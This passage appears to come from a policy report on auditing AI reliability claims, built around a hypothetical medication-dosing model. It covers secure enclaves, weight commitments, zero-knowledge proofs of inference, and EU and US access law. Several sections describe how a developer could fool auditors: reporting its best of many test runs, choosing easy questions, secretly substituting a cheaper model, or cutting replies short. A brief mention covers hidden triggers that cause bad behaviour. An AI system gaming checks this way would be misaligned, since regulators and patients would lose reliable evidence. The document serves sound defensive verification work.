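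The developer has to check the results of an auditor's requests as well as the requests themselves. An auditor who knows that an activation of 2 multiplied by some weight gives 6 can work out that the weight is 3, and enough results like this would reveal a whole layer. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend a process that lets developers object to particular requests and has someone settle the dispute. They consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

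Limiting how much data leaves the server also helps. Rinberg, an Anthropic researcher, says the company has adopted upload limits because weights are far larger than text. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits each take up 200 GB, whereas 3,000 answers of 2 kB each take up 6 MB. Activations are also much larger than text. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,000 produces nearly 1 MB of them per token at 16-bit precision, even counting only each layer's output, so 3,000 answers of 100 tokens would produce about 290 GB. An auditor using a probe should therefore run it on the developer's server and take away only its scores.

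The auditor has to trust the developer more when a gradient search finds no failures than when it finds one. If the search returns a question that makes the model recommend an overdose, the auditor can confirm the failure by asking the ordinary product the same question. But when the search returns nothing, the auditor has to trust that the server ran the whole search on the right model.

An on-site room reduces that need for trust. The auditor works at the developer's offices, on computers that hold the weights, and can watch the search run and change it when it gets stuck. The developer reviews anything the auditor wants to take away. It can also give the auditor an account that expires, limit it to the files the audit needs, and log every action. The auditor still has to trust that the model in the room is the one patients use.

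On-site evaluation is slower and requires travel, but it has good precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Some AI companies already do something similar by embedding outside evaluators.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't easily read or change what happens inside. The chip also signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. This lets a developer and an auditor work together without revealing their secrets to each other.

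Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the grading program.
2. The auditor sends these to the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single score.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the score to that model, those questions and that program, and the enclave publishes it.

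The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them. For claim (a), the enclave should also send the answers to the auditor, because pharmacists need to read them.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and cost about 48 times as much per token. That is still affordable for a small model, since 3,000 answers of 200 tokens would take just under four days and cost about $35. Schnabl and colleagues expect that multiple to fall to about five with GPUs that support enclaves.

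A bigger problem for a reliability audit is that the model had to be quantized to fit in the enclave. The quantized version scored 51.4% on a broad test of knowledge, while the full-precision version scored 58.9% on a GPU. The lower precision explains part of the gap. The enclave can prove that the quantized version came from the full-precision one, but not that the two are equally reliable. To verify a claim that allows one error in 1,000, auditors need to test the version patients get.

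The auditor and the developer also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They could repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a false result would go unnoticed only if every chip produced it, but then a flaw in any one chip could leak the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They were also generally not practical for the most powerful models, whose weights are several terabytes in size.

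### Committing to a version

A cryptographic commitment fixes a model's identity without revealing the model. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes that string. Changing even one weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. At 1 GB per second, hashing 2 TB of weights takes about half an hour.

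The string alone doesn't prove which model patients are using, but it prevents the developer from later presenting a different model as the one that passed the audit. The commitment should also cover the product's instructions, filters and settings, since changes outside the model caused the Claude Code problems in 2026. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers send commitments for every saved version of a model to an independent body.

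Auditors can use commitments too. If the auditor publishes a hash of the test questions before the test, the developer can later check that nobody changed them to get a worse result. A developer that publishes a hash of its item-level records every night can't edit them later without being detected.

An auditor with an on-site room and a commitment can easily check which model is in use. The auditor picks some of the answers patients received, reruns the questions on weights that match the commitment, and compares the results. The answers won't match exactly even with the right model, so the auditor needs to allow for small differences.

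### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that the model with a published hash produced answers to a specific set of 3,000 questions, and that a specific grading program marked 2,998 of those answers right. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

To make one, the developer runs the model and records every intermediate number. It then writes the whole run as a huge set of equations, commits to the numbers in them, and answers random challenges about whether the equations hold. A simple example shows why a few random challenges are enough. Suppose someone claims that

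(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) = *x*² + 4*x* + 2

The two sides are equal only when *x* is 0. An auditor who picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 will therefore catch the mistake 999 times out of 1,000. Proof systems combine all the equations from a model's run into a few polynomials like these and choose *x* from a far larger set, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing. To hide the weights, the developer mixes random numbers into everything the auditor sees.

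These proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2024 system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. In *Sable*, Solberg (November 2026) proved a 4,096-token run through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The system's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If each question to the medication model, with its instructions and answer, came to 4,096 tokens, proving all 3,000 answers would take a little over three days and cost about $190.

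However, Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A developer that wants to keep its model secret could therefore allow about six audits of this size.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released the same month, does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 Maverick and averages about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard.

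FlashProve also accepts a reply that the company has cut short. If the medication model wrote "Take 400 mg, unless you have kidney disease" and the company delivered only "Take 400 mg", the proof would still pass.

Both systems' proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding isn't consistent enough for an exact proof. Solberg's version chose a different top token than the original model 13.7% of the time, and scored 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. The proof would apply to patients only if the developer gave them the whole-number version.

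*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking random pieces of an ordinary run and allowing for rounding errors. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and 10% is still 100 times an error rate of one in 1,000. The method is also slow so far, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

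Some methods require less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one whose proofs an auditor can check in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the weights, and the method assumes that a substitute model's activations would look different.

### A valid proof of a bad test

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer did a calculation correctly, but not that the calculation was a good test of reliability. The developer of the medication model could produce a valid proof of a misleading result in several ways. It could choose 3,000 easy questions about painkillers for adults and prove a perfect score. It could use a grading program that looks for the right number and so accepts "Never take 400 mg" when the correct dose is 400 mg. It could also run 20 tests and prove only the best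 result.

To prevent this, the auditor should choose the questions after the developer has committed to the model, and pharmacists should grade the answers. But an auditor who can do that through an ordinary account already has good evidence for claim (a), and the proof adds only that the answers came from the committed model.

That is more useful after the audit, when the auditor wants to know whether patients are still getting the model that passed. Suppose the company secretly sends a fifth of questions to a cheaper model. Statistical tests often miss substitution on this scale. If the auditor instead picks 30 replies at random and demands a proof for each, the chance that all 30 came from the right model is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. At Solberg's prices, the proofs would cost about $2. The company would have to use the whole-number version and keep the records needed to make the proofs, but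 it wouldn't have to prove every reply.

### What is ready for frontier models

| Safeguard | Main cost | Largest model shown | Usable for frontier models now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for white-box tools | Building it and reviewing requests | Commercial models, for fine-tuning | Yes, for specific tools |
| On-site room | Travel and supervision | No technical limit | Yes |
| Secure enclave | 48 times the GPU cost in a prototype | 8 billion parameters in that prototype | Not for the largest |
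| Commitment | Under an hour of computing | No technical limit | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 70 to 90 times normal processing for FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | Only as a prototype |

The computation needed for proofs has fallen so quickly that a regulator who rules them out now should reconsider soon. FlashProve's developers have also proved that the protocol is sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they have only tested the programs that run it.

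For now, a regulator auditing the medication model should require a commitment to the weights and settings, test claims (a) and (b) through ordinary accounts, and use an on-site room to search for overdoses. None of this requires the weights to leave the building, so fear of theft is a poor reason to refuse an auditor white-box access altogether, though it is a good reason to control how the auditor gets it.

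## What access current laws and agreements provide

A developer that can share its model safely may still refuse unless a law or agreement requires it to. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the widest legal right of access and can demand a general-purpose model's weights. But its main reasons for doing so are systemic risks and breaches of the rules for such models, not error rates. The European rules on accuracy have not taken effect yet.

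### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, archived by AGORA as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets accuracy rules for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of regulated products that need an outside assessment before sale, including many medical devices. The medication model would probably be in the second group.

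Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate to an "appropriate" level and to perform consistently throughout its life. The developer must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. This would make claim (a), that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, a legal declaration. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people, which for the medication model should include children.

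The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or choose the metric. A developer could declare the model's score on a medical exam, which is easier to measure but less useful than the share of wrong answers patients receive. Article 15 doesn't mention calibration either, so claim (b), that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, would remain voluntary.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities check a developer's declarations by examining its documentation and its training, validation and testing data. The documentation must include test logs and dated, signed test reports, which come close to item-level records. Authorities can also request a system's automatically generated logs, although the Act doesn't explicitly require these to contain the full text of questions and answers. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based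 on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Authorities can also test the product. EU product-safety law lets them acquire samples under a cover identity. Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke (2024) note in their legal commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, that authorities can do this remotely. A health authority could therefore test the medication model through ordinary accounts without identifying itself, which would make it hard for the developer to give the authority a better model than patients get.

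Some systems also need approval from a notified body, an organisation authorised to certify products. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body gets the same kinds of data and can ask the developer for more tests. If it isn't satisfied, it can run its own. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

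This order suits claim (a), because access to the weights adds little to a test of the average failure rate. It is less suited to claim (c), that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose, because a notified body might have to spend months on tests that find no overdose before it could use gradients to search for one.

Many high-risk systems under the EU AI Act are never assessed by a notified body, an independent organization that checks compliance. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need this assessment. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, assesses the tool itself.

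### What the EU postponed

The accuracy rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but authorities have little to enforce with it until the requirements for high-risk systems take effect.

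One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Developers therefore know they will have to declare accuracy, but not which measurement methods will be accepted under an official standard.

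Even in August 2028, the rules may not cover every medication model on sale. A system on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that often updates its model might lose this exemption quickly, but it could argue that retraining the same network on newer data doesn't change the design. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which ones.

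### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, since August 2026. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check that the company is complying with the Act, if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

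Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to a model's weights and the computers that run it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

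The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity for the access, which matters for a reliability test because an auditor limited to ten questions a day would need 300 days to ask 3,000. It can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluation, which would help keep test questions out of later training data. But the company can only do this if it knows which requests come from the Commission, so the evaluators can't pose as ordinary users. A careful evaluation would test the model both through this access and through an ordinary account, and compare the results.

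The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Having spent that year working inside an AI company doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

These powers are broad enough to check any of the three claims about the medication model, but finding a legal reason to use them is difficult. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to public health, so the Commission could arguably investigate a widely used model that often gave dangerous medical advice. A dispute over whether the medication model gets 1 or 2 answers in 1,000 wrong would be much weaker grounds for an investigation.

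The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can order the company to provide access and explanations and to keep data and documents. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, and appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. National authorities still oversee regulated products, such as medical devices.

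Suppose people ask a general chatbot about drug doses, but its developer doesn't sell it for medical use. The EU's AI Office can demand access to the chatbot, but the AI Act doesn't require the developer to declare how often its answers about doses are wrong.

### What "appropriate" access means

Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Signing it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would. The Code calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

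"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to these standards:

| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries, including to versions with fewer safeguards | Statements about the results | At least 20 business days |
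| AL2 | State of the art | Also log-probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | More innovative | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code. They argue this partly because the Code requires companies to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release. They infer that companies should also provide these versions before release, since the risks and costs would be similar. This inference is reasonable, but a company could reply that a duty to provide something after release doesn't imply a duty to provide it earlier. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to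 interpretation and that they relied on public information about current practice.

They classed AL2 as state of the art because companies had already offered most of its parts at some point, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities. They classed AL3 as "more innovative" because, as far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. If companies start giving outsiders the same access as employees, some of AL3 could become state of the art.

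The three levels group kinds of access in ways that don't suit a reliability audit. An auditor who wants to check how the medication model's developer graded its test needs full transcripts, which come only with AL3. AL3 also includes gradients, which that auditor doesn't need and the developer has good reason to protect. Charnock and colleagues say a company can mix levels, so it could offer black-box access with full test records. But none of the levels includes usage logs, which the auditor needs to learn what patients ask.

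The time limit also affects reliability testing. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. At a minute per answer, two pharmacists who each grade all 3,000 answers need just over six working days, so a week is slightly too short for even the smallest test of claim (a). In 20 business days, four pharmacists working in pairs could grade about 19,000 answers, enough for a test that allows ten mistakes and is much less likely to fail a good model.

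### American laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. But SB 53 doesn't give those bodies a right to test the model or read item-level records.

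New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's requires a yearly independent audit.

| Law or agreement | Takes effect | What outsiders get | Right to test the model? |
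|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Published documents, and incident reports to the state within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Published documents, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Published documents, and company records for the auditor | Not clearly |
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |

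The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on Illinois's SB 315, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law sets requirements for access, retention and publication. The law centers on a company's framework for catastrophic risks. An auditor can check much of that from records and interviews, for instance by confirming that the company ran the tests it promised, and might never query the model.

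California has also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop standards for them, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. None of these measures gives auditors any access, but they could affect who is allowed to check the medication model.

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By the end of that month, each has to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team, and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of the listed commitments sets a deadline for finishing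 an audit or specifies what the auditor can see. A company could meet the auditor commitment by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit based on its own summaries.

All three state laws focus on catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon. This definition would not cover harm from a medication model that injured patients one at a time, even if the total exceeded 50.

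For claim (a), consumer-protection law is more useful. The FTC can demand documents from a company it is investigating. Its case against Workado, which sold the "98 percent" accurate text detector, shows that it will act on a false accuracy figure. But the FTC usually acts after a company has made the claim to customers, while a regulator that approves products can ask for evidence beforehand.

### Access that companies offer

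Several developers now give outsiders more access than any American law requires. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar offer.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, responded within a week with a letter setting out conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition said evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor. It also said they should be able to reach the company's board, publish their results, and work without fear of retaliation. Each company, it said, should admit several evaluators with different specialities.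 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists, signed the letter. The coalition's members include METR, which companies were likely to choose as an evaluator, so the coalition had an interest in the terms as well as expertise.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. It compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI's approach is closer to the letter's request for several evaluators, while Anthropic's gives one evaluator unusually wide access.

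Wide access doesn't guarantee a good audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also worried that embedded evaluators would befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise the company. Both concerns are sensible, but they conflict, because auditors who talk to employees every day learn the most and are also the most likely to become their friends. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of that knowledge would be lost.

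Government institutes have had access for longer, through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test several versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies also shared details of how the safeguards work, known weaknesses, and the scores their filters gave to particular messages. This is substantial grey-box and outside-the-box access, but its purpose was to find ways around the filters. An institute could learn a lot about whether a model helps with a biological weapon without measuring how often it gets a drug dose wrong.

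Two sets of rules written by evaluators and researchers could make such arrangements more consistent. The AEF-1 standard, published in 2025, requires enough technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. The access requirement is vague, but it suits reliability claims better than a fixed level of access would. An auditor checking a printed confidence score could ask for very little, while one checking how the developer calculates that score could ask for log-probabilities.

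Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which they regard as the highest level reached in current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies, and they say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

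Suppose the medication model's developer says it ran one test of 20,000 questions and pharmacists graded every answer. An auditor at the lower levels could read the report, interview the pharmacists and look for inconsistencies, but might miss a second test the developer had hidden. Unlike the American state laws, the proposal explicitly covers unreliable performance, and Brundage and colleagues give false medical information as an example of a failure developers need to prevent.

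### Who can publish the results

An auditor who finds that claim (a) is false can't warn patients without a right to publish. METR has the strongest right to publish under the company agreements. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei's original proposal said these could cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish.

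OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. How much these terms limit assessors depends on what counts as confidential and how long a delay can last. A month's delay could be reasonable for a security flaw that OpenAI needs to fix, but would be hard to justify for a wrong accuracy figure that customers rely on.

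Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that companies would make redactions for political and commercial reasons, not technical ones. This is a serious risk in reports on dangerous capabilities, where the details that show how bad a problem is may also help an attacker. Reliability results are easier to publish, because a statement such as "The model got 12 of 10,300 answers wrong in tests between 3 and 14 November" reveals no trade secret and would not help anyone build a weapon.

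Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full version could check whether the redactions were fair, which readers of the public version can't do. Illinois's law also has publication requirements, so a company there can't keep its audits entirely private.

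The Commission's experts potentially have the widest access, but they must keep what they learn confidential and have no independent right to publish. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the evaluation either. Confidentiality makes sense for weights and source code, but a customer who wants to know how reliable a model is might learn more from METR's report than from a much deeper official investigation.

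### How much of this helps with reliability claims

Regulators and companies have good reasons to test for dangerous capabilities first. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a test after release may come too late, and the public can't safely run that test. However, anyone with an account can start checking how often a released model gets drug doses wrong.

Some of the access negotiated for dangerous-capability tests would also help an auditor check claim (a): a stable version of the model, its system prompt, its settings, enough time and the developer's own test records. Other parts would give the wrong failure rate, because dangerous-capability evaluators switch off the filters and look for the prompts that get the most out of a model, which patients don't do.

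The EU's high-risk rules are the best fit because they require a declaration of accuracy and let someone check it against test records and the product itself. Until those rules apply, auditors mostly depend on a company's goodwill to see usage logs. METR's staff at Anthropic have broad, employee-like access and may be able to see such logs, but METR specialises in catastrophic risks and has little reason to check medication doses. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. An audit team for the medication model would therefore need pharmacists.

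## What developers would have to disclose

Most current laws decide what an auditor can see by the type of product or the size of the company. A regulator could instead base disclosure requirements on what the developer claims. A developer that advertises a failure rate would have to disclose the evidence for it, but little would be required if the developer promised nothing about accuracy.

Texas has tried something close to this with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the company's definitions to learn how "critical" differs from "severe".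 The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to disclose how it defines and calculates any metric it advertises.

Disclosing a metric's definition and method would reveal whether the metric is meaningless, but a hospital still couldn't tell whether the number was right. Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries with no such errors to support either of its figures. The FTC's order against Workado, which sold the "98 percent" accurate text detector, goes further by requiring the company to hold evidence for its claims and file four yearly compliance reports. A general rule could combine the two by having developers publish the definition and method,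 hold the evidence from the day the claim appears, and show it to the regulator on request.

A developer could escape this rule by replacing "fewer than 1 wrong answer in 1,000" with "trusted by doctors". This is a serious weakness, because the rule would then penalize developers who make precise claims. For high-stakes uses, the regulator can require a claim in a set form. The regulator would choose the unit (wrong answers per 1,000 patient questions) and define "wrong", and the developer would fill in the number. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, leave the choice of metric to the developer. For other uses, the regulator could tolerate vague claims and hope that buyers treat a missing figure as a warning, which hospitals are more likely to do than patients.

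### What each claim requires

| Claim | Least access that can verify it | Records the developer must supply | What remains unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong less than a stated share of the time | Black-box, plus outside-the-box for usage data | A random sample of real questions, or the mix of topics; the product's settings | Rates too low to sample affordably; performance if usage changes |
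| Right as often as its displayed confidence suggests | Black-box | The meaning of each word or percentage; logged answers at that confidence | Calibration in groups nobody thought to test |
| Right as often as a hidden score suggests | Grey-box | The formula for the score, and any threshold | Calibration in groups nobody thought to test |
| A list contains the right answer 95% of the time | Black-box for measured coverage, outside-the-box for a guarantee | Calibration cases, with scores, dates and settings | Whether future cases will resemble the calibration cases |
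| Accurate when it answers | Black-box, plus outside-the-box for usage data | The rule for counting refusals and hedged answers | Whether refusals fall on a group nobody listed |
| Never makes a certain mistake | Source code, if an ordinary program enforces the limit; otherwise none | The program and its data | The claim itself, if it rests on the model alone |
| As reliable as at launch | Black-box, repeated, plus outside-the-box for changes | A dated record of every change; recent usage data | Small declines between tests |
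| Tested in a certain way | Outside-the-box | The test plan; item-level records of all runs; a search of the training data | Runs the developer kept off the record |

Every row of the table includes records, but the second column does not list white-box access. White-box access can help an auditor refute a "never" claim but not confirm one.

Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a model and information about it generally can't replace each other. In their example, an evaluator who can only query the model may miss a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even after reading the whole training set. For reliability claims, missing information is more often the problem. For example, an auditor with the weights still can't tell how many failed tests the developer threw away.

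### The evaluation file

A regulator could check these records most easily if every developer kept them in a single file with a standard layout. Here is a file for claim (a), that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the medication model's answers are wrong.

| Part | Entry for the medication model |
|---|---|
| Claim and operating conditions | Version 4.2, with its filters on, answering questions that adult patients type in English, contradicts the official prescribing information in fewer than 1 answer in 1,000, as judged by two pharmacists |
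| Test plan | Registered on 1 June. On 1 July the regulator picks 20,000 of June's questions at random |
| Item-level records | Every question, full input, answer, stated confidence and mark, for two runs. A server fault ended the first run after 600 questions |
| Grading | Code that ran and graded the test. An AI grader screens every answer, and pharmacists read those it flags. It catches 80% of this model's wrong answers |
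| Version and settings | Hashes of the weights, instructions, filters and dose list; temperature; a limit of 500 tokens per answer; one retry after a network error |
| Usage data | Number of questions by drug and age group; children's doses make up 1% |
| Notice of changes | The developer tells the regulator before changing anything under "version and settings", and each month if the mix of questions shifts |

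The regulator picks the questions after the developer has registered the plan, so the developer can't run the test privately first. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for such plans that covers the exact model version, the randomness settings, the limits on length, time and retries, and the date of access.

The plan also needs a decision rule. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends fixing the margin before anyone sees the results and allowing an inconclusive verdict. For claim (a), the model passes if the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 0.1%, and fails if the 95% lower limit is above 0.1%. Any other result is inconclusive, which means the developer can't advertise the figure but the regulator hasn't found it false.

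Item-level records can reveal problems that a total score hides. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 1,000 logic puzzles about which animals fear which others. Models' results clustered closely by the animal in the correct answer, so the score partly measured which animals a model tended to name. Similarly, a medication model that tends to say "400 mg" would do well on a test where that is usually the right dose.

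*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder fault, found by rerunning public tests. The official records for one set of reasoning problems showed blank answers from a model called Pythia, each scored zero. When the researchers reran the model, it gave answers and scored a little above zero.

Small developers may object to the cost of disclosure. The paperwork should be manageable, because the answers already exist by the time a test ends, and Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts records from three common testing programs into one format. Grading costs more: at $100 an hour, having two pharmacists each spend a minute on each of 3,000 answers costs $10,000. A small developer could instead claim fewer than 1 wrong answer in 100, which requires only 300 answers, all of them right, and $1,000 of grading. Tying the cost to the strength of the claim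 seems fair, but a rich company can still afford to prove more about an equally good product. A regulator could narrow that gap by paying for some of the grading.

### Checking the file

Suppose the developer reports 8 wrong answers out of 20,000. Lee and colleagues showed how far grading errors can distort a score, so the regulator first recalculates the result to correct for them. If the grader catches 80% of wrong answers and 8 were confirmed, it has probably missed 2 more. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 0.09%, and the model still passes.

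Next, the regulator compares the records with the plan. The plan allowed a retry only after a network error, but the developer's code also retried 40 answers that had been cut off at the 500-token limit. Patients don't get a second attempt, so pharmacists grade the 40 original answers. They find 6 wrong, mostly because the cutoff removed a warning. The estimate rises to 16 wrong answers in 20,000 and the upper limit to about 0.13%, which makes the developer's test inconclusive.

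The regulator also runs its own test, as it would have done regardless of what was in the file. It picks 10,500 recent questions at random from the logs, submits them to the product through ordinary accounts, and has pharmacists grade every answer. It decided beforehand to allow five mistakes, and it finds four. The upper limit on the error rate is about 0.09%, so claim (a) passes. The regulator judges the current product on this test alone, because accepting a pass on either test would give the model two chances.

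These answers include too few at 90% confidence to confirm claim (b), that such answers are right 90% of the time. If the claim is true, about a tenth of them should be wrong. The regulator found only four wrong answers in total, so probably no more than about 40 were given at 90% confidence. Confirming the claim to within two percentage points takes about 865 such answers. The developer would have to find the rest in its logs, which is a good reason to record the confidence of every answer.

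The regulator can now decide whether to ask for deeper access:

- For claim (a), it has no reason to. If its own test had found 40 mistakes, it would have asked for the original server logs, to see if the records were false, before asking for the weights.
- For claim (b), it needs log-probabilities only if the product calculates confidence from them and patients never see the score.
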